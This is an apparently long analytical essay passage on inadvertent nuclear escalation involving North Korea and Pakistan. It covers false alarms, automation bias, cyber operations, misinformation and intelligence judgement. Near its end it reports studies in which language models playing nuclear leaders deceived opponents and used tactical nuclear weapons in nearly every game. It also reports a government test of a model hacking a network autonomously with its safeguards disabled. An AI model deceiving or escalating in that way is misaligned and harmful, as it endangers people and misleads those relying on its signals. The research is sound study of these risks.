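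38 North describes North Korea as short of materials and labour, and says it often adapts foreign open-source software with few changes. Those limits would make it hard for the country to train an advanced model of its own. They would hinder a simple system with fixed rules less, since the Soviet Union developed Perimeter with Cold War computers. North Korea's weak early warning is a more serious problem, because even a simple system needs a way to tell an attack from a fault such as a broken cable.

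The word "automatically" in North Korea's 2022 nuclear law is poor evidence of machine control, because a legal duty to retaliate can bind officials without involving any machine. An automated system would send the launch order itself when its sensors detected the conditions for retaliation. North Korea has announced the legal duty, but there is no public evidence that it has built such a system.

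Delegating the launch decision and automating it might both deter a decapitation strike, since either could lead to retaliation after Kim's death. The difference matters most after a false alarm, when an officer with a prepared order can still telephone another base, wait a few minutes or refuse to believe that Pyongyang has been attacked. A fully automated system would make only the checks its designers had thought to include.

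## Mistaken signs of attack: warning systems, cyber operations and false information

Inadvertent escalation can begin with a conventional attack that the other side mistakes for a nuclear threat. Suppose South Korea bombs a radio relay to disrupt North Korean artillery, and North Korea thinks an attack on its nuclear missiles has begun. If North Korea fires a nuclear weapon in reply, both sides will have chosen to attack, but each will have misread the other. SIPRI distinguishes this from deliberate escalation, which a state intends, and from accidental escalation, which results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. A North Korean nuclear strike to halt an invasion would be deliberate escalation. If Pakistan had answered India's stray BrahMos missile in 2022, the escalation would have begun with an accident.

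### When a conventional attack looks like disarmament

Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a major conventional war creates pressures that could drive leaders to decisions they do not want. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, traced these pressures to ordinary land, sea and air operations, using the 1980s military competition in Europe as the main case. Air forces attack radars to protect their aircraft, and navies hunt submarines to protect their ships. If some of those radars also warn of nuclear attack, or some of those submarines carry nuclear missiles, the victim sees its deterrent shrinking and cannot tell whether the attacker intended this. Posen rejected the view that small and medium nuclear powers can easily reach a stable balance.

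Some satellites, radars and communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state that loses such equipment may think its enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons, a mistake Acton (2018) calls "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation Through Entanglement*. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls strikes on shared equipment "incidental attacks" when they are meant only to help win the conventional war. According to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the US Defense Department acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missile forces could unintentionally weaken China's nuclear command.

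Acton thinks these risks would very probably arise in a war between any two nuclear-armed states, but has studied only the United States, Russia and China in detail. Outsiders do not know how much equipment North Korea's nuclear and conventional forces share, but a poor country has good reason to use one network for both. North Korea is rumoured to have once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command. If it did, almost any attack on its communications would have been an attack on its deterrent.

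Aircraft and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads cause similar confusion. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near North Korea to show conventional strength. Acton (2020) notes in *Is It a Nuke?* that these aircraft lost their nuclear role in 1994 and the United States later modified them so they could not carry nuclear weapons. North Korea nevertheless described one flight as a "surprise nuclear strike drill". This may have been propaganda, but if its officers believed it, they were preparing for a nuclear attack that those aircraft could not carry out.

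Acton also points out that in 2020 only the United States and Russia could order a nuclear reply before incoming warheads exploded, though China was moving in that direction. For North Korea and Pakistan, the more serious mistakes are therefore those that build up over hours or days before anyone fires. A government that wrongly believes enemy aircraft are carrying nuclear weapons has time to disperse its launchers, fit warheads or loosen control, and its enemy can misread each of those steps.

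Kroenig and Massa (2021) object in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* that this kind of confusion has never led to nuclear use. They examine the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and find that states used or threatened to use dual-capable weapons for decades without any leader choosing nuclear escalation. Pakistan's restraint after India struck its air bases in May 2025 fits their argument. This record is good evidence that a few ambiguous strikes will usually not start a nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence about a long bombing campaign against a state with about 60 warheads and limited ability to see what its enemy is doing, because no such campaign has taken place.

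### A lost radio link in Korea

Suppose North and South Korea have been fighting a conventional war for three days, and the commander of a North Korean nuclear missile unit loses contact with Pyongyang during the night. Kim Jong Un has given the commander authority to fire if the leadership is under attack. The table lists three possible explanations for the lost contact, with invented but plausible numbers.

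| Explanation | Chance of it happening that night | Chance that it would cut the link | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power failure or broken cable at the relay | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| South Korean jamming or bombing aimed at conventional forces | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| The start of an attack on the nuclear force or its leaders | 5% | 100% | 5% |

If only one of these events is happening, the chances in the last column add up to 40%. The most alarming explanation accounts for 5 of those 40 points, so the commander should put its probability at about 13%. In peacetime the same silence would almost certainly mean a fault.

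The commander then hears explosions near the base. If these are three times as likely during an attack on the nuclear force as under the other explanations, the chance of such an attack rises to 30%. Next, a nearby radar stops transmitting. If this is also three times as likely during such an attack, and is independent of the other evidence, the chance rises to 56%.

But if the radar and the radio relay shared a power line, one bomb could have disabled both. The radar's failure would then add no further evidence of an attack, and the chance would still be 30%. Treating the two failures as separate evidence would wrongly raise it to 56%, enough to make a leader fire if their threshold was an attack being more likely than not. People easily make this error under stress. Data-fusion software would make it too if its designers had treated the failures as separate evidence, and its display might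 show 56% without indicating that the figure assumed no shared power line.

Waiting would give the commander better evidence. Suppose the unit's launchers have a 10% chance of remaining untouched for the next hour if the nuclear force is under attack, and a 90% chance under the other explanations. If they are still untouched after that hour, the chance that such an attack is under way falls from 30% to less than 5%. But if the attack is real, the unit will probably lose launchers during that hour, so a commander with vulnerable weapons finds it hard to wait.

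### Why most warnings of a rare attack are false

An alarm's reliability depends on how often attacks happen as well as on the quality of the detector. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on any day is one in 10,000, the system will raise about ten false alarms and one genuine alarm in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. An alarm therefore has only a 9% chance of being genuine, even though the system classifies 99.9% of days correctly.

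| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alarms on quiet days | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Peacetime, with a detector ten times better at avoiding false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Crisis, with the original detector working normally | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Crisis, with jamming and unusual troop movements | 1 in 100 | 2% | 33% |

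Officers are right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. But a crisis also produces more of the events that confuse sensors. An officer who accounts for the greater danger of attack but not for the extra false alarms would put the chance that the warning is real at 91% when it should be 33%.

For 95% of peacetime alarms to be genuine, the system could raise only about one false alarm every 500 years, a rate too low for anyone to confirm by observing the system in operation.

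On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that an American first strike would begin with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but if he had confirmed the warning, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

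Petrov doubted the warning mainly because five missiles could not disarm the Soviet Union. A North Korean or Pakistani officer could rely on that reasoning much less. Five missiles could destroy a leader's bunker or a few command posts, so a state that fears a decapitation strike cannot dismiss a small attack as implausible.

AI might have recognised the reflections, but only if its training had prepared it for them. Engineers have recordings of many missile tests, so they can train software to tell whether an object is a missile. But to teach it what a nuclear attack looks like, they would have to simulate one, and the software would learn their assumptions about how a nuclear war begins. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) similarly argues that AI may detect launches well and still lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat.

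### Whether people trust a machine's warning too much

Automation bias would make false alarms more dangerous, because an operator might accept one that other evidence contradicted. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people take a machine's advice in a military task. It surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and South Korea. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made each recommendation right or wrong.

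People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained, participants changed their answers most often after advice from a human analyst.

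Changing an answer is not always a sign of bias, because people who can barely do a task have good reason to accept help. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and distinguished good AI advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In rounds where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Among trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores and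 other differences.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. But both groups failed to take correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Some participants may have distrusted the AI and others may have been sure of their own answers, but the experiment could not separate these two causes.

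These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers will believe whatever a screen shows them, but they are less informative about a nuclear crisis. None of the participants came from North Korea, Pakistan or India, and cadets faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. The experiment also could not measure whether people wrongly relax when a machine raises no alarm. Kahn and colleagues add that a military's procedures can cause the same errors as bias if they require operators to trust a system more than it deserves. This matters in North Korea, where an officer who questioned an official warning might fear punishment.

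Long periods without errors may make automation bias worse. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. If a nuclear warning system had worked well for 20 years, people would be very inclined to believe it the first time it was wrong.

### Cyber operations against command systems

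An intruder in a military network may want to read messages, disrupt conventional operations or stop nuclear orders from getting through. A defender who finds the intrusion may not be able to tell its purpose. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) warn that early-warning radars and satellites appear vulnerable to non-nuclear weapons and perhaps to cyber weapons. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim treats the cyberattack as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

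AI is rapidly getting better at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded in the same tests. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

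The tests do not show that the model could enter a nuclear command network. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Military networks may also have no connection to the internet, run on unusual equipment, and have backups as simple as a courier with a written order. North Korea's or Pakistan's networks could be less well protected than the one in the test, but there is not enough public evidence to tell how secure they are.

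The missing security team matters for escalation as well as for the chance of success. The AI Security Institute notes that its earlier test networks did not penalize a model for setting off alerts. In a nuclear crisis, being detected could be the most dangerous outcome. If an American agency entered a North Korean network solely to locate conventional forces, and North Korean technicians discovered the intrusion on the second day of a war, they might conclude that the network would fail when Kim needed it. He could then switch to slower backups or, before losing contact with his commanders, give them authority to fire.

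As intrusions become easier, more governments and criminal groups can carry them out. A victim is then more likely to find an intruder in its network during a crisis and to blame the wrong party. Pakistan would probably suspect India first, even if someone else was responsible.

An intrusion can mislead the attacker too. A government that believes it has disabled its enemy's command network may expect a first strike to succeed, then discover that the missile crews had a backup.

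### Fabricated recordings and images in May 2025

False information spread widely during the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. One video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft. Its makers had put fabricated speech over footage from an earlier press conference, and several Indian news outlets reported the claim as true. An AI-generated image showed the cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins. Much of the other false material needed no AI, because people presented video-game scenes and old clips from other wars as footage of the conflict.

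Social media users claimed that Indian strikes had caused a radiation leak at the Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear weapons store. The International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked.

No public evidence shows that any of these fabrications changed a military decision, though both governments held their crisis meetings in secret, so some influence could have gone unreported. Both governments had radars, pilots' reports and intelligence services, and their armies could speak to each other directly. The fabrications may have had more effect on the public, since people who have just seen their side apparently winning may not want their government to accept a ceasefire. This effect is hard to measure, because view counts do not show how many people believed a video.

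A forged nuclear signal could do more harm than a forged report of lost aircraft. Indian officials would have had trouble telling a forged announcement from a real one in the hours between Pakistan's announcement of a National Command Authority meeting on 10 May and the defence minister's denial. North Korean missile units could easily dismiss a fabricated broadcast of Kim's death while they could still contact Pyongyang, but a commander who had lost contact might believe it because it would explain the silence.

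### How AI could expose a false alarm

AI could also prevent some of these mistakes. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or notice unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Such programs would have been useful in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist.

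A second check is very valuable if it fails for different reasons than the first. In the peacetime example above, an alarm had a 9% chance of being genuine. Suppose a separate system confirms 99% of real attacks and only 1% of false alarms. If it confirms the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to 91%, and if it does not, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if both systems use data from the same faulty satellite, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

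Faster analysis of warnings could give leaders more time to think. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and staff need six to check the warning, the leader has four minutes left. Software that did the check in one minute would leave nine. The government would lose the extra time if it responded by planning to launch sooner.

People would also have to believe the software when it indicated that nothing was wrong. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The cadets often failed to take correct advice, which suggests that training people to resist false warnings may not teach them to trust the software when it correctly indicates that there is no threat.

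The United States would gain the most from such tools, because it has the most sensors to feed them, and India would gain more than Pakistan. Those gains could still help the weaker states. If an American analyst correctly recognises a North Korean launch as a routine test, the United States has one fewer reason to attack. But North Korea itself would still detect very little, since software cannot analyse what no sensor has recorded. Schelling's suggestion that the richer side pay for the other's warning system would address this directly. But Kim would have little reason to trust warning data from the United States, and a better system might also help him fire before an attack reached his launchers.

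## Judging decision-making in states that publish little

A North Korean commander who loses contact with Pyongyang is far more dangerous if Kim Jong Un has already authorized the commander to fire. No public source shows whether Kim has given any unit that authority. States that protect their weapons by hiding them have good reason to keep such arrangements secret. The Institute for the Study of War expects North Korea to refuse arms control partly because inspectors would learn where its nuclear sites are. Outsiders therefore have to infer Kim's orders from evidence that is mostly about other subjects.

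| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and constitutions | Who formally holds authority, and what the government wants others to believe | Secret orders, or whether officers would obey them |
| State media | What the government chose to announce, and when | What it staged or left out |
| Satellite imagery | Buildings, vehicles and activity at known sites | Who can order a launch |
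| Exercises | What units have practised | How they would act under fire with their radios jammed |
| Defectors | Details of the offices they worked in | Anything they had no access to |
| Intelligence estimates | A judgement that draws on secret sources | How good those sources are, if the public version omits them |
| Analogy with other states | The pressures that shaped earlier command systems | Which pressure will prevail this time |

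Satellite imagery provides strong evidence about a state's equipment but weak evidence about its decisions. According to Davenport, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in September 2022 that North Korea's nuclear test site was prepared to support a test. No test followed in the next three years. He also reported that an enlarged enrichment hall at the Yongbyon nuclear complex looked complete from the outside, but satellites cannot count the centrifuges inside.

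38 North infers from North Korea's simulated nuclear strikes that its forces are already proficient at authenticating orders and handling nuclear material in wartime. The drills show that crews have practised firing, but they are weaker evidence about authentication, because outsiders know them largely through state media and the crews practised without radio jamming. In April 2024 state media announced the first drill under a nuclear management system called "nuclear trigger", but did not say who could operate the system if Kim were dead.

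Silence is even harder to interpret. North Korean state media reported none of the country's missile launches in August 2026, including the launch of about ten missiles that South Korea and Japan tracked on 20 August. The Institute for the Study of War takes this as a sign that North Korea is developing new missiles. But South Korea's defence minister thought the missiles fired that day were probably 600 mm rockets, which Kim had already shown off in February. Kim may instead have wanted less publicity while President Trump was seeking a summit.

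Iraq shows how hard it is to judge defectors. Hussein Kamel, who had run Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes, fled in 1995 and told United Nations inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. He was largely right. But before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence relied heavily on an engineer code-named Curveball, who a few years after Kamel had described mobile biological weapons factories that he had made up. A defector who knew North Korea's launch procedures would be so rare that analysts might have no second defector's account to compare.

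Analogies support opposite conclusions about how North Korea should control its nuclear weapons. Smith and Bernstein note that other nuclear states' experience suggests a country facing much stronger enemies should disperse its weapons and let more people fire them. North Korea's one-man rule, however, suggests that Kim should keep tight control even if this makes his forces less ready.

Pakistan and India publish much more. Pakistan's laws identify the offices represented on the body that decides on nuclear use, and retired Indian officials argue in print about striking first. But the best-known account of Pakistan's nuclear thresholds still comes from Kidwai's 2002 conversation. Pakistan has published nothing that settles whether an officer with a Nasr battery could fire it after losing contact with headquarters.

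### How a 2022 clause became news in 2026

In May 2026 many news organisations reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a nuclear strike if an enemy killed Kim. The sentence they quoted had already appeared in the Business Standard in September 2022, when North Korea passed its nuclear forces law. *North Korea allows ‘automatic’ nuclear strikes to protect Kim* (2022), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, covered the same clause.

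North Korea's 2022 law says a strike "shall" be launched if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, while Article 89 of the new constitution says only that Kim Jong Un "may" delegate his authority. Neither passage mentions Kim's death, and an attack could meet the law's condition while he is still alive.

The earliest accounts of North Korea's amended constitution were fairly accurate. On 6 May Lee Jungchul, a professor at Seoul National University, presented the text to reporters who cover South Korea's Unification Ministry. The Asia Business Daily noted that the text explicitly gave Kim command of the nuclear forces for the first time. NK News was more cautious, writing of a "purported" charter that appeared to let someone other than Kim receive nuclear command authority, according to ConstitutionNet's *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification*.

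South Korea's National Intelligence Service briefed a parliamentary committee the next day, and two lawmakers described the briefing to reporters. Their account, as reported in the Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, does not mention automatic launch. The article's English text has a different mistake. It describes nuclear authority as delegated *to* Kim, when Article 89 lets him delegate it to others.

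People may have begun to confuse the two documents when journalists used the old law to explain the new constitutional article. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* relays a Korea JoongAng Daily report on the briefing. Its body describes Article 89 and then quotes the nuclear law, but its headline puts the automatic strike in the constitution.

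Later versions dropped more of the context. On 9 May an agency report in The News announced a constitutional change and then quoted "the revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law", so readers could still notice that the words came from the law, not the constitution. Fox News, repeating a Telegraph story, attributed the same words to "the updated provision" without naming the law. Aris (2026), in *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*, attributed the claim of an automatic response to South Korean intelligence. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* returned to "updated Article 3" but gave its source only as a news report. By then IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* was reporting that South Korean intelligence officials had "confirmed" the change.

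North Korea's parliament may also have revised the nuclear law in 2026, though none of these reports contains evidence that it did. Even if it did, the automatic strike would not have been new, because the sentence quoted in May 2026 differs from the 2022 translation only in phrasing, and its last nine words are identical.

The story also seemed plausible because the United States had seized Venezuela's president in January and Khamenei had died in February, which gave Kim an obvious motive for a new policy. But a motive is poor evidence of when he adopted it. A former deputy director of South Korean intelligence told DW that the amendment gave Kim the "exclusive right" to use nuclear weapons. Within a month, then, readers could find three accounts of the same amendment: that only Kim could order a launch, that he could let others order one, or that a launch would follow automatically.

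The text North Korea published in November matched the version South Korea had obtained, according to the Korean press reports Cole cites. Anyone could have found the error in May by comparing the quotation with the 2022 law. The story looked well established because many outlets repeated it, but most of them were repeating one another.

Specialists can also drop the caveats from their own earlier work. In June the Institute for the Study of War wrote that North Korea "may" be pursuing a more decentralised command structure and that Kim's willingness to delegate in practice was unclear. In August the Institute cited that work as assessing that North Korea "is adopting" such a structure, and drew conclusions about arms control from it. It mentioned no new evidence about command in between.

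### Why a threat reveals so little

Even an accurate report of the threat in North Korea's 2022 clause would not show whether Kim had arranged to carry it out. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Business Standard, expected the clause to depend on people. A senior party official might confirm that Kim had died in the fighting and then release the weapons. The clause's wording fits that arrangement, a computerised launch system and a bluff about equally well.

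Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should change a belief. An analyst multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first. Suppose a state that has pre-delegated launch authority has a 90% chance of publicly threatening automatic launch, and a state that is bluffing has an 80% chance. If the analyst starts with even odds, the threat multiplies them by 90/80, or 1.125, and raises the probability of pre-delegation from 50% to only 53%.

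An analyst who began at 20% would move to 22%, and one who began at 80% would move to 82%. Both could reasonably say the threat supported their view, and they would still disagree almost as much. It would take 19 independent pieces of evidence this weak to move an analyst from 50% to above 90%. Nineteen speeches by the same government would not be enough, because a government that bluffs once has good reason to repeat the bluff, so the speeches are not independent evidence.

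Vulnerable states gain by making retaliation look certain whether or not it is, so their threats are poor evidence that they are prepared to retaliate. A threat would be more informative if bluffing were risky. Keeping armed missiles with front-line crews, for example, risks theft and accidents every day, so a government is less likely to do it just for show.

### More than 20 experts and very little evidence

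Smith and Bernstein spent 18 months on their 2022 study of North Korean nuclear command. They reviewed the policy and academic literature, studied other nuclear states' command systems, and interviewed more than 20 intelligence, policy and military specialists. In March 2022 they tested their interim findings at a workshop of outside analysts and current and former officials. They briefed American and South Korean government offices between May and July and finished the study in August.

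This is a sensible way to work out Kim's options and the drawbacks of each, but a much weaker way to discover which one he has chosen. Smith and Bernstein describe no interviews with North Korean officers, and they call the available evidence "murky at best". Most interviewees thought North Korea's statements about nuclear command were still aspirational. Most also doubted that a launch system without human involvement would be viable there, though Smith and Bernstein do not rule it out.

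Agreement among specialists can be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 20 people each have independent evidence that is twice as likely if Kim Jong Un has pre-delegated launch authority as if he has not. Their combined evidence would multiply the odds that he has by more than a million. If they all rely on the same state media announcement, the odds should only double. The interviewees certainly had different experience, and some may have seen secret reports, but nobody outside the study can tell how much their evidence overlapped.

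Government assessments can rest on the same public sources that analysts already use. Smith and Bernstein quote the US Defense Intelligence Agency's judgement that only Kim can release nuclear weapons. The agency cited his "public policy statements and legislation" as its basis. An analyst who counts both the legislation and the agency's assessment as evidence may be counting the legislation twice.

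The lack of clear evidence for a successor in nuclear command is some evidence that none has been arranged, because such preparations would be hard to hide. If a real arrangement had a 70% chance of producing visible signs, and there were no false signs, then seeing none would lower the probability that an arrangement exists from 50% to 23%. If the chance of visible signs were 10%, the probability would fall only to 47%. Pre-delegation of launch authority is even harder to detect. Kim would probably delegate at the outset of a crisis, so years without signs in peacetime would reveal almost nothing about it.

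The study has held up well, partly because it made few firm predictions. It suggested that North Korea might be moving towards a mix of central control and delegation, and warned against concentrating on any one model. The automatic-strike clause a month later and the delegation clause in 2026 both fit its framework, but so would almost anything else Kim could have done. The framework is useful to a military planner who has to prepare for several possibilities, but much less useful to anyone who needs to predict what North Korea will do next.

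### Counting warheads and judging intentions

Estimates of North Korea's arsenal differ by more than a factor of two, although they should be easier to make than judgements about Kim's orders because reactors and enrichment halls are visible. The last column assumes one launcher for each warhead and an independent 95% chance of destroying each launcher.

| Source and date | Estimate | Chance of destroying every launcher |
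|---|---|---|
| President Trump, August 2026 | 57 warheads | 5.4% |
| SIPRI, January 2026 | About 60 assembled; material for at least 90 | 4.6% for 60 |
| 38 North, July 2026 | 60–100 weapons | 4.6% to 0.6% |
| Lee Sangkyu, Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, late 2025 | 127–150 weapons | 0.15% to 0.05% |

These four counts are not independent. 38 North cites SIPRI's 2026 yearbook for its range, and the lower end matches SIPRI's estimate of assembled warheads. Trump gave his figure to reporters, and the Institute for the Study of War, which relays it, gives no basis for it. The figure may come from an intelligence estimate, but it is more precise than any outside observer's knowledge of North Korea is likely to be.

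Part of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. Analysts first estimate how much uranium and plutonium North Korea has made, then divide by the amount in each weapon. If it has 1,500 kg of highly enriched uranium, that is enough for 60 weapons at 25 kg each, or 100 at 15 kg each. An undiscovered enrichment plant would raise both figures. Some of the material may also be in storage or still in the production line, so North Korea could have far fewer finished warheads than its material would allow.

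Estimates of a secretive state's arsenal can be very uncertain. In 2017 the Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly estimated that North Korea had up to 60 nuclear weapons, while SIPRI estimated 10 to 20. SIPRI's estimate reached about 60 only in 2026, when production was accelerating. If the agency's figure was right and referred to finished weapons, SIPRI's current estimate is probably too low. If the agency was counting how many weapons North Korea had enough fissile material to build, the two 2017 estimates might have been compatible.

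The American intelligence community's National Intelligence Estimate of January 2023, declassified that June, considered how Kim might use his nuclear weapons through 2030. Its analysts judged that he would most likely continue to use them for coercion, making threats or limited attacks to win concessions, and was less likely to adopt an offensive strategy of dominating the peninsula by force. 38 North cites the estimate as the first official American assessment to recognise offence as a separate part of North Korean strategy. Someone who read only that citation could miss that the analysts thought coercion more likely.

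American intelligence analysts grade likelihood and confidence separately. Under their standards, "very likely" means an 80–95% chance and "almost certain" means 95–99%. In their 2023 estimate on North Korea, they thought Kim would "almost certainly" consider riskier forms of coercion as his arsenal grew. They also called coercion the "most likely" of three possible strategies, but that only ranks it first, and its chance could be only 40%.

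High, moderate or low confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. Two analysts may both call an event 70% likely, one with high confidence because several good sources agree, the other with low confidence because the estimate depends on one informant. A single new report should change the second analyst's estimate much more. Kim may not have decided what he will do in 2030, so no source can remove all the uncertainty from a judgement about his plans for that year.

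### What later records revealed

Analysts can test some past judgements against archives, recordings and the memories of people who took part. In an estimate of 19 September 1962, American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because that would be inconsistent with its past behaviour. The first missiles had already arrived. Photographs taken by an American U-2 aircraft on 14 October, less than a month after the estimate, showed that the analysts had misjudged Soviet intentions.

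The Soviet force in Cuba was larger and better armed than the photographs showed. It had about 42,000 troops, several times the American estimate, and roughly 100 tactical nuclear warheads, which American leaders did not know about when they considered an invasion.

The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov said in 1992 that Moscow's commander in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis had been allowed to use some tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. But documents released later showed that the defence minister had not signed the written order granting this authority, and that cables sent on 22 and 27 October forbade nuclear use without Moscow's approval. Khrushchev may have given the authority orally that summer and then withdrawn it. Even with a senior participant to question, historians took years to establish who was allowed to fire the weapons, and this changed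 during the crisis.

Whether Soviet leaders feared an attack in 1983 is still disputed. In November that year NATO practised nuclear release procedures in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces raised their alert level. American analysts concluded in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board judged that conclusion overconfident and found that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". Its report stayed secret until 2015. Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used records from the Soviet bloc to argue that its leaders had not expected an attack. The opened archives have advanced the debate but not settled it, because military alerts and private fears leave different kinds of record.

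American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in October 2002 that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Saddam had allowed doubts about his weapons to persist, partly to deter Iran. Analysts had treated his evasiveness as evidence of hidden weapons, but a weak ruler who had given up his weapons might also have been evasive.

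The United States also captured recordings of Saddam's private meetings. In one from January 1991, when Iraq did have chemical and biological weapons, he discussed preparing them for use. He said that if commanders heard someone else's voice instead of his, they should take the order from that person, which would be devolution to a successor. Iraqi officials gave a different account in 1995, telling United Nations inspectors that commanders had advance authority to fire these weapons if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad. Both arrangements may have existed. American leaders had neither the recording nor the officials' testimony during the war.

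These cases are famous because analysts got important things wrong, so they cannot show how often such assessments fail. But they suggest that evidence about weapons usually arrives sooner than evidence about who is authorized to fire them. Reliable information on the command arrangements took at least four years to emerge from Iraq and three decades from Cuba, too late to help anyone deciding whether to attack.

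### Wargames and language models as substitutes for leaders

Wargames let researchers run the same crisis repeatedly. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gave 580 players a crisis in which cyber weapons could affect nuclear command. Players who feared for their own command systems had no immediate urge to fire nuclear weapons first. Players with a way into the enemy's system posed a greater danger, because overconfidence in that access encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability in players' own systems also made pre-delegation and automation more attractive to them.

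The players' behavior is useful evidence that ordinary, informed people respond to vulnerability as the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence about Kim, because the players were not risking their lives or their country. A team that can argue openly is also a poor model of a government in which contradicting the leader is dangerous.

Language models are much cheaper than human players, and a researcher can run them hundreds of times. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested whether the models behave like people. They had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which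 model the researchers used and on whether it chose for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players.

The simulated players were far too agreeable. Describing all of them as pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the models' decisions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to simulate a particular ruler, because telling a model that it is Kim Jong Un may change its vocabulary more than its choices. Newer models may play a role better, but nobody has the records of Kim's real decisions that researchers would need to check the performance.

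In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how AI models make decisions by setting GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices.

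At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered or made concessions, although some reduced the level of violence. The models also used deception and reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more willing to escalate when it faced a deadline.

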